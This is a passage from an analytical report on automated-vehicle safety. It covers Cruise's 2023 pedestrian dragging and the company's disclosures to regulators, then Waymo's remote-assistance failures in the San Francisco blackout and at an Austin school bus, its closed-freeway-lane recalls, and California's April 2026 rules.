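No company could check a confidence score to that level of accuracy, because doing so would take millions of recorded collisions. A high threshold might not have helped, since the software could have been very confident that the woman was beside the car. It is not publicly known whether the software scored its side-impact finding.

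A better rule would keep the car still after it hits a person, or anything that might be one, until its sensors have located that person clear of the car or somebody has checked. Failing to detect anyone under the car should not count as evidence that nobody is there, because the sensors cover that area poorly. Koopman similarly recommends that the position of every vulnerable road user be "unambiguous" before the car moves.

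This rule would reduce the car's autonomy only slightly. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise, lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. The rule would apply more often than that, because it would also stop the car after it hit a cardboard box or a traffic cone, but still much less often than a threshold that the software checks at every junction.

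### Too late for remote staff

A remote assistant at Cruise's centre in Arizona connected about five seconds after the impact, when the car had been pulling over for about three seconds. The video was slightly delayed, and the software began its final stop less than a second after the assistant connected, so nobody could have understood what was happening and halted the car in time to make much difference.

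Cruise's remote assistants might have prevented the dragging if the car had waited for them. Notes from an internal Cruise review record one assistant describing the woman landing on the bonnet and the sound of bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not interview that assistant to confirm the account. Exponent accepted that an alert driver who had felt the impact would not have driven on without checking.

But waiting for the remote assistant would have protected the pedestrian only if the assistant had then refused the pullover. Cruise's remote staff classified the crash as a "minor collision", and the company took two hours to upgrade it to its most serious category. An assistant who thought the collision was minor might have approved the pullover. The assistant would have needed to see the whole collision and be sure where the pedestrian was before letting the car move.

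Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. Rafaela Vasquez's inattention in Tempe is a reason to doubt that a safety driver would have prevented the first impact, but even a distracted one would probably have noticed that the car had hit someone.

### A person, a railway and a fire

A car should stop if it is unsure whether someone is under it, although staying still can also do harm. When the Cruise car came to its final stop, one of its tyres was resting on the woman's leg. The emergency crew asked Cruise to keep the car there until they could free her. Unlike the software, the crew could see how she was trapped, so it was for them to decide when the car should move.

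The same rule could be fatal on railway tracks. Suppose a robotaxi's main sensors fail halfway over a level crossing. It needs to travel 13 metres to clear the tracks, which takes about nine seconds at walking pace. A train at 80 km/h that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 250 metres to stop. If the train is 20 seconds away, the car has time to creep off the tracks but perhaps not to wait for a remote assistant. In the formula above, *s* is close to one. The car should move even if there is a fair chance that someone is under it, because the train would hit that person too. Since April 2026, California has required companies to report whether a stranded car stopped on rail tracks.

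A fire beside the road can grow more dangerous while the car waits. Smoke also impairs the cameras, so the software becomes less certain as the car gets closer. A car that stops when its confidence falls below a threshold may stop in the smoke with passengers on board, in the way of the fire engines. It would be better to stop at the first sign of smoke, while the car can still turn round. If it is already beside the fire, it should probably drive on slowly as long as its radar shows a clear lane, although radar may miss a crouching firefighter. If the lane is blocked, the passengers may be safer getting out.

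Cruise ranked technical faults mainly by how well the car could still drive. With a moderate fault, the car pulled over at the side of the road. With a more serious one, it slowed down while steering away from dangerous places such as junctions. If the main driving system failed completely, it stopped quickly in its lane. A car with that kind of failure has few other options, but stopping on a level crossing could lead to a collision with a train.

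For this reason, a minimal risk condition cannot be a fixed manoeuvre. Whether stopping reduces risk depends on what is under the car, behind it and coming towards it. A safety case should therefore set out where the car may stop, when it must leave that place and what information it needs before it moves. It should also cover the approach to places where stopping is dangerous, because a car that enters a level crossing only when there is room on the far side is much less likely to have to choose between stopping and moving.

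### The recall

On 2 November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how it detects and responds to collisions. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. It did not claim that the update would make the software anticipate a collision in the next lane or brake sooner.

Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the crash. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance was 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower. The crash therefore makes the higher rate more plausible, though a single crash can't settle the question. At the higher rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have such a collision about every two and a half weeks.

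The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the problem. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, called the crash an "edge case" and decided with the chief operating officer to keep the cars on the road, where they stayed for another three weeks.

### What Cruise told officials

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company met officials that day. In its meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, Cruise played or tried to play the full video over poor internet connections, then waited for questions without mentioning the dragging. In notes from a preparatory meeting, the deputy general counsel had described the dragging as the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise discussed it with the city's police, fire and transport departments.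 Cruise kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her, even after senior staff knew this was false.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators, but it did not interview them. Bad connections cannot explain why Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. Koopman points out that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had both approved a draft that omitted the dragging.

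On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise later agreed to a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and at least two years of closer federal oversight. NHTSA had discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise, so its ability to intervene depended on evidence that the company held. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, cites a news report that the injured woman received more than $8 million.

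Cruise never regained its permit to run cars without a driver in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024 and kept the technology for its driver-assistance system, Super Cruise. NHTSA had been investigating whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It closed the case in January 2025, when none of the cars were on public roads. It found that they had taken avoiding action in all five collisions but did not decide whether they had been careful enough beforehand.

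## Waymo's remote assistance: the San Francisco blackout and an Austin school bus

Cruise's remote staff connected too late to prevent the dragging in San Francisco. Waymo's cars often ask for help while stopped, which gives staff time to look, but a car may then depend on getting a correct answer. Two failures occurred within a month in the winter of 2025–26. Waymo's staff could not keep up with the cars' questions during a blackout in San Francisco, and one of them gave a car in Austin, Texas, the wrong answer about a school bus.

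### How a Waymo car asks for help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. Waymo replied on 17 February that its remote assistance agents do not watch particular cars. When the driving software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of agents, and a free agent with the right certification takes it. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. Andrew Miller (2026), who writes a newsletter about automated driving, says agents see the car's camera feeds and sensor data. On average the car gets an answer within "a matter of seconds", and the agent returns to the pool.

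The software sometimes sends a request to a remote agent even when it could confidently continue, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent replies. The software can also reject an agent's advice. In Waymo's example, an agent suggested a path, but the car had detected a cyclist about to enter that path and waited until the cyclist had gone.

Waymo's remote agents do not steer its cars, with one exception. If a car has stopped on a fast road without getting fully onto the shoulder, a specially trained agent in the United States can move it forward a short distance at 2 mph, using fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

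Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which makes one agent for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. Only agents in the United States deal with collisions, police officers and towing.

Markey's office criticised the use of overseas staff, partly because messages between them and the cars have a median delay of 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. The extra tenth of a second makes little difference when a car is standing still and avoids collisions without help. The office's other objection, that the agents in the Philippines hold only local driving licences, is more reasonable, though Waymo trains them in American road rules.

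All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles send requests for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it would be a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the software resolves most of the requests itself. That may be true, but without that figure nobody outside Waymo can judge whether 70 agents are enough.

Philip Koopman suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it requests help. The argument is weak for most requests, because the agent does not supervise the driving and the software keeps monitoring the road. It is stronger when the car will not move without an answer, because a person is then making a decision about the road that a Level 4 system should be able to make itself, or else stop safely without making.

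### What the auditors checked

The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025. Its staff spent several days at one of the centres watching training and daily work. They also examined cybersecurity and checked that the agents advise the cars but do not drive them. The auditors confirmed that Waymo follows the best practice for remote assistance published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo manages its safety case, and Waymo (2025) reported that the process met the consortium's guidance and an international standard.

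An outside audit is better evidence than Waymo's word, but the auditors checked only whether Waymo has sound procedures and follows them. A company can manage its safety case carefully and still include a false claim. Companies in the industry also wrote the best practice, and Aurora says that it led the work on the definitions. When Waymo described the remote assistance audit to Markey, it mentioned no test of what happens when requests outnumber agents. An auditor who visits only on ordinary days won't see how the system handles such a surge. Waymo announced the audits in November 2025, a month before the blackout.

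### Seven thousand dark signals

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 customers of the utility PG&E had no electricity at one point. Traffic signals went dark across the city.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at some junctions the software first sent a request to an agent to confirm that the car could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, Waymo (2026) said that a car that has sent such a request waits until an agent has dealt with it.

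The table combines Waymo's filing with the city's, the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and for some hours Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins to call some cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
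| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stationary Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ring Waymo about a car that is blocking a street near a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and return of its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of trouble with automated vehicles |

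Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and in more than 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself. The city calculated that as many as 64 stops ended only when somebody collected the car. Waymo points out that some of the stops happened in ordinary traffic jams and had nothing to do with signals.

The city identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle for 41 minutes. City staff had more urgent work than filling in reports, so the true number was probably much higher. Waymo's figure, however, overstates the number of cars stranded at dark signals.

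By Waymo's account, the backlog began at about 5 p.m., nearly three hours after firefighters had to move the car at the substation, so it does not explain that incident.

### A queue of waiting cars

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived that evening or how long the agents took over them. In the following illustration, the figure of 70 agents is real but dates from two months later, and the other numbers are assumed. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can clear 140 a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. Clearing that queue would take over four minutes if no new requests arrived, and 15 minutes if they kept arriving at 100 a minute.

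The same agents would keep up with 130 requests a minute, and people on the street would not notice how close the agents were to their limit.

The illustration is too pessimistic for a fleet of 829 cars, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If each car drives for just over four minutes between requests, the fleet again sends 200 a minute at the start, but the rate falls as cars join the queue. The queue levels off at about 180 cars, each waiting a little over a minute for an agent, which might go almost unnoticed in a city that has lost its traffic lights. But if crowded junctions are harder to judge and the time per answer doubles to a minute, the queue grows to about 470 cars and the wait to nearly seven minutes, about five times as long.

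Waymo plans its staffing from past request rates in each city, the time of day and the mileage it expects. This works well when cars request help for unrelated reasons. If unrelated requests averaged 100 a minute, more than 140 would arrive in only about one minute in 15,000. A blackout can give hundreds of cars the same reason to request help at once. Under the rule for when to ask a fallible helper, a car should request help less readily as the wait grows, but Waymo's cars kept sending requests and waiting for answers during the blackout.

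Stanford CIS noted that some stationary robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free one car before another could move. That is difficult for agents who handle each car separately.

### Fixes, and a failure of planning

Waymo has made two changes to address the backlog. Its staff now receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. They can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there receive the reason for the dark signals and send fewer requests.

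In the illustration, requests would have to fall by 30%, from 200 a minute to 140, for the agents to keep up. Marking the region could plausibly achieve that, but the cars would then cross more junctions without an agent's confirmation. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can do this correctly. If none of them involved a mistake, the true mistake rate is probably below about one in 2,300. But an agent had confirmed some of those crossings, and Waymo has not disclosed how many. Marking the region could also cause mistakes once power returns to some junctions but not others, if it made the software too likely to treat a signal it cannot read as a dark one.

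Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the jams an "operational management failure". The city's records support him. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message. In December they made 31 calls, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in remote assistance requests that had left cars stopped.

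Waymo's defence is that the blackout was unusually large. Police had to direct traffic, and the city advised people to stay at home. Waymo also told the state regulator that the event raised no safety issue that needed new rules. This is hard to accept, because Waymo knew that its cars waited for confirmation and that power cuts happen. It also had the alert for sudden surges working within six weeks, so it could presumably have built one earlier. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will withdraw robotaxis from service if necessary. Waymo took the equivalent step 55 minutes after its requests surged.

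At a hearing of San Francisco's supervisors on 2 March 2026, Waymo's Sam Cooper accepted that the company "did not perform well" (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Waymo and the city agreed that companies rely too much on emergency crews to move stranded cars. The supervisors doubted that Waymo's promises were sufficient (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The city wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and joint exercises with local agencies to test them. California has since added emergency-response duties to its rules.

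### A wrong answer in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what happened next. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

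Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Lack of a licence is an unlikely explanation, because Waymo's agents without American licences work in the Philippines and this agent did not. The NTSB has not said what the agent saw or why the answer was wrong. The cars driving past may have made the bus look inactive, but that is a guess.

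The office also treats the incident as evidence against the companies' assurance that their vehicles will ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject advice that contradicts its own information, such as a suggested path where its sensors detect a cyclist. In Austin, the car sent its question because it was unsure about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the wrong answer.

The car had correctly stopped before it requested remote assistance. Without an agent, it might have waited until the bus left, a delay of about a minute.

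The NTSB is also investigating a similar incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### The recall and the inquiry into it

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses, for a different reason, for months before the agent's mistake. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off.

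Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its software not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to get out of the way.

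Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a correction in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on 2 December to issue a formal recall. In October, NHTSA put the fleet's driving at two million miles a week. At that rate, the cars drove about 12 million miles between the first known case and the start of the repair.

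Waymo attributed 12 citations to this fault, the last on 14 November. Austin's school district counted 20 violations by 1 December, so the rest either came later or had causes that Waymo did not link to the recalled software. On 20 November the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). On 1 December, two weeks after the repair, a Waymo car passed a bus whose lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* (2025).

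Waymo said that the repair had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street that January morning, so the human standard may well be low. But the district had asked Waymo to pause for a few hours each school day. Waymo would have lost some rides, but the pause would have removed the risk while it checked the repair.

NHTSA announced an inquiry into the recall on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. It did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the repair date (quoted in Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

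That reply deserves some weight, because going from twelve citations in seven weeks to none in about five months of term time would be a large improvement. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or witness catches it and somebody follows it up, so citations may undercount violations.

NHTSA also has to establish why the later incidents happened. The car on East Oltorf Street drove on after an agent's answer, not because its software had determined that it was blocking the bus. The recall's main correction was not designed to stop a car from acting on an agent's answer. If agents caused many of the later incidents, the repair may have worked as intended even though cars kept passing buses.

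### What a safety case would have to claim

The blackout and the school bus incident need different safety claims, even though a company could find evidence on most days of the year for a single claim that its remote staff support the cars safely.

| | An answer that comes too late | A wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | There are enough agents for the largest foreseeable burst of similar requests, or the company withdraws cars before a queue forms | Two agents must agree before a car may pass a possible school bus |
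| Training | Agents can recognise a surge and deal with the most urgent cars first | Agents misread a bus's signals less often than a stated rate |
| Lost connections | A car that gets no answer within a set time parks without one | A car stays where it is if the agent's picture is frozen or unclear |

Evidence from ordinary days does not support the staffing claim for a blackout, because requests on those days are mostly unrelated to one another. A company could test the claim by simulating several hundred cars at dark signals and timing real agents as they respond. It should also have separate staff to answer emergency services, so that a surge of requests from cars does not leave a dispatcher on hold.

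Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a school bus without adding much work. If its cars asked 200 questions about buses each school day, and one answer in 1,000 wrongly released a car, a car would wrongly pass a bus about once a week. With a second agent whose errors were independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 school weeks. But both agents would see the same glare on the same camera, so the second might repeat one in ten of the first one's errors, and a car would wrongly pass a bus about once in ten weeks. The second agent would add 100 agent-minutes of work a day. Using two agents at dark traffic signals as well would have doubled the agents' load during the blackout.

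The training claim needs a measured error rate. Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request, retrains them every six months and suspends their certification immediately after a mistake. As with the stops after a lidar failure, establishing an error rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without an error, but here Waymo could use recorded encounters, with 100 agents answering 30 each. Waymo also measures how long agents take, which gives them a reason to answer quickly even when the picture is unclear. The test should therefore run at the speed of real work and allow "cannot tell" as an answer.

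If a Waymo car loses its connection, it can carry on to a suitable place and pull over, and if one remote assistance centre fails, another takes over. In the blackout the connections held but the agents were busy, so cars waited at the junctions. Aurora requires more broadly that its trucks remain safe if nobody responds "for whatever reason", for example by pulling off the freeway. Under the same requirement, some of the robotaxis would have left the junctions, as long as they could find space at the kerb.

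An earthquake could cut the power and the mobile network at the same time. The cars would then receive neither answers from remote agents nor news that a region was blacked out, and the company could not call them back. A safety case for San Francisco would have to show that several hundred robotaxis could each, without help, find a place to stop that left room for a fire engine.

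## Waymo on closed freeway lanes, 2026: recalls and California's ban

Remote assistance can help a car only when its software requests it. Between April and November 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times, and in many of these cases the software seems to have registered no uncertainty about whether the way was open. Waymo had begun running robotaxis on California's freeways in November 2025, and the state's DMV banned its driverless cars from them a year later.

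### From the first entries to the ban

The table combines Waymo's June recall filing (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) with press accounts of the autumn, mainly Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all |
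| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it finds the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides to recall the software in 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the cars, and from 25 June begins to return them to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
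| 6 November | Waymo changes where its cars may drive on freeways, to reduce the risk |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | The DMV bans Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo recalls the software in 4,488 cars, without a final remedy |

The June update made the software better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to spot planned closures earlier and give remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. The return to freeways was probably gradual, since Holt (2026) reported it only on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

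In one of the autumn incidents, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. According to Rivers, the car moved briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes 13 times in the 38 days up to 18 May and 11 times in the 40 days up to 9 November. These counts cannot show whether the June repair helped, because the fleet may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn. Waymo's count for the second recall begins on 1 October, so it does not show whether any cars entered closed lanes during the summer.

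On 30 November Waymo was still working on a remedy, and its driverless cars were still off the freeways.

### Errors the software did not doubt

Waymo has not disclosed the confidence scores behind these entries, so we have to infer from the cars' behaviour whether the software was unsure. If its confidence in the lane were low, it would normally slow the car down. In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, Waymo said, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. Elliot Slade, a passenger in another incident that May, told CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, that his car had sped up despite construction signs and lights. That is one frightened passenger's account, but it fits Waymo's description of cars driving through the zones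 "at speed".

A confidence threshold cannot keep a car off a closed ramp that the software scores above the threshold. Suppose software scores how likely each ramp is to be open, and a fleet passes a million open ramps and 1,000 closed ones. The software recognises 980 of the closures, scores five at 0.60 and scores the other 15 at 0.999, a score many open ramps also get. A threshold of 0.95 would stop the cars at the five but not at the 15. Catching those 15 would require a threshold above 0.999. If 300,000 open ramps score 0.999 or lower, the cars would refuse 20,000 open ramps for every extra closure they caught, and some would slow sharply in fast traffic to do so.

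Better calibration would not solve this. A score of 0.999 allows for one error in 1,000, while 15 closures among 300,000 open ramps is one in 20,000. The software's scores would therefore be more cautious than necessary, but the fleet would still drive into 15 construction sites.

The other cause Waymo gave, a wrong ranking of hazards, can lead a car into a closed lane even when its software detects the closure. Suppose the software assigns a 95% probability that the next lane is closed and a 20% probability that a stalled car is blocking the car's own lane. If the penalty is 10 for hitting the stalled car and 1 for entering a closed lane, the expected penalty is 2 for staying and 0.95 for moving over, so the car moves over. It would do so even if the software were certain that the lane was closed. If the engineers raise the penalty for entering a closed lane to 5, the expected penalty for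 moving over becomes 4.75, so the car stays in its lane and brakes. It would still swerve into the closed lane if the software calculated with certainty that the stalled car was there and that it could not stop, which may be the right choice if the closed lane is empty.

Another recall that spring involved an incident on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes a defect that could make a car slow for standing water and then drive into it. In this case the software had apparently detected a problem but responded too weakly. A rule that stopped the car whenever it was unsure about water would have worked there, but it would not have helped the cars in Phoenix.

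Waymo has said less about the autumn entries. It told Reuters that they arose from unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In an interview with The Verge quoted by Clubic, Philip Koopman said he thinks Waymo's cars have trouble with details such as a gap between two cones because the company has moved to "end-to-end" software, which learns to drive from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Such software can go wrong when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar arrangement. His explanation fits what happened in May, when seven cars drove between cones, but he has no access to Waymo's software, and the filings do not mention this cause.

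To catch this kind of error, the car needs information from a source other than the software making it. A road authority's list of planned closures would have covered the Phoenix zones, and Waymo's June changes included better use of such information. Such a list fails when a crew sets out its cones somewhere else or starts early. A runtime monitor that detects cones by their shape could overrule the planner, but it would need to tell a closed lane from a row of cones along the shoulder.

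Waymo could also close a stretch of freeway to the whole fleet after one car wrongly enters it. Seven cars entered closed lanes on the same day in May because they shared the same software, so the seventh was no more likely to recognise the closure than the first. If several of them entered at the same place, this would have prevented the later entries there. But somebody has to notice that the first car is in the wrong place, and the car may not report it.

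Speed also makes remote assistance less useful. If an agent takes ten seconds to answer, a car at 100 km/h travels about 280 metres in that time. A car that needs advice has to brake before it gets any, or it may pass the closure before the agent replies.

### The officer behind the traffic

On the day it filed the second closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another about police officers who direct traffic by hand. This recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes based on the filing. A Waymo car stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

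A crash report that Waymo sent to the federal government in May, reposted in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same event, though the exact date is redacted. The crash happened in Austin at about 10 a.m., at 8 mph, and nobody was hurt, but both cars needed towing. An officer had directed the other driver into the junction. Waymo wrote that its car had stopped and then proceeded "after cross traffic cleared", and did not mention an officer telling it to stop. If this is the same crash, the omission is an example of the pattern Jang found, in which companies' written accounts play down their cars' part.

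The software recognised the officer's signal, so a higher threshold for recognising hand signals would not have helped. It failed because it treated the instruction as over once it could no longer detect the officer. Uber's software made a similar mistake in Tempe when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Waymo's cars also used to stop for school buses and then drive on before the lights had gone off or the stop arm had folded in. In each case the software acted on its latest observations and ignored something it had already detected.

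A safer rule would have the car follow an officer's instruction until an officer waves it on or a remote agent confirms that the officer has left. The car would sometimes wait at a junction after the officer had left, usually for a few seconds. Delays would be longer in a blackout, when officers direct traffic at many junctions and agents are already busy with traffic lights that are out.

Waymo began installing its correction in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. After its cars entered closed freeway lanes, it restricted freeway driving within a day. It may have acted faster partly because a company can keep its cars off freeways but can't predict where police officers will be standing. Until the correction was ready, Waymo could have told its cars to ask an agent at every junction with an officer, but it is not clear whether it did.

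### Who can take the cars off the road

Four tools acted on Waymo's fleet from outside the car in 2026, and they differed a great deal in speed and reach.

| Tool | Who decides | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on where the cars drive | Waymo | One day after the entries of 18 May | Any road in any city, until Waymo lifts them |
| Voluntary recall | Waymo, which files it with NHTSA | 25 days after the entries of 18 May, 10 days after those of 9 November | Every affected car in the country |
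| Permit restriction | California DMV | Two days after the entries of 9 November | Driverless cars in California, until the DMV lifts it |
| Defect inquiry | NHTSA | Opened five days after the Santa Monica collision, but almost a year after the school-bus repair | The whole country, though cars keep driving meanwhile |

A company's own limits on where its cars drive are the quickest response to a fault, but partial ones depend on how well the company understands the fault. In April Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures, and a month later seven cars entered lanes under construction. On 6 November it changed where its cars could drive on freeways, and three days later three more entered closed lanes. A complete limit, like the pause in freeway rides that began in May, works without knowing the cause, but it is the most disruptive for the company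 and its passengers.

Waymo owns all of its cars and updates them remotely, so a recall does not itself take any car off the road. It finished its hand-signal fix 13 days before filing that recall. It filed the June recall before updating the cars, and at first described the remedy only as software improvements and extra operating procedures. It amended the filing on 2 July, once the cars had the new software.

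The recall still requires the company to publicly document the defect, the number of affected cars and what it has changed. Anyone could then compare the autumn entries with the repair meant to prevent them. NHTSA is making a similar comparison in its inquiry into the school-bus recall, asking why violations continued after the repair date. AutoSpies reports that the hand-signal recall came partly out of discussions between Waymo and NHTSA, so a "voluntary" recall may follow some pressure from the regulator.

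The DMV's restriction was the only one of the four that stopped the cars immediately and was outside Waymo's control. It covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It added that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents.

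In 2023 the DMV took 22 days to act against Cruise and suspended its driverless permits entirely. This time it acted faster and more narrowly, leaving Waymo's service on ordinary streets untouched. But the DMV has authority only in California, and Waymo was using the same software in Phoenix. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, and made this public about a week after the DMV's order took effect. If it had refused to pause them, NHTSA was the only regulator that could have acted nationally, and it usually begins with an investigation.

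### California's rules of April 2026

The California DMV approved new rules for driverless cars in April 2026. Its *Order to Adopt*, which covers commercial service, sets out what a company must show to get a deployment permit and what it must be able to do afterwards.

A company must first test for at least 50,000 miles on public roads throughout its intended operational design domain. For cars without a driver, those miles have to be driverless. A permit holder that wants to change the permit's terms, for example by expanding its domain, must test for another 25,000 miles. Makers of heavy trucks need 500,000 miles with a driver and 500,000 without, and may drive up to 400,000 of them in other states.

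It also has to submit a "comprehensive description" of a safety case and a description of the evidence behind it. The case must cover faults, hazards that arise without a fault, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations, in line with relevant standards. The DMV may ask for more information and consult outside experts. This goes further than UL 4600, which does not require a company to show its case to a regulator. A description can still leave out the weakest evidence, so the value of the requirement depends largely on how often the DMV asks to see the evidence itself.

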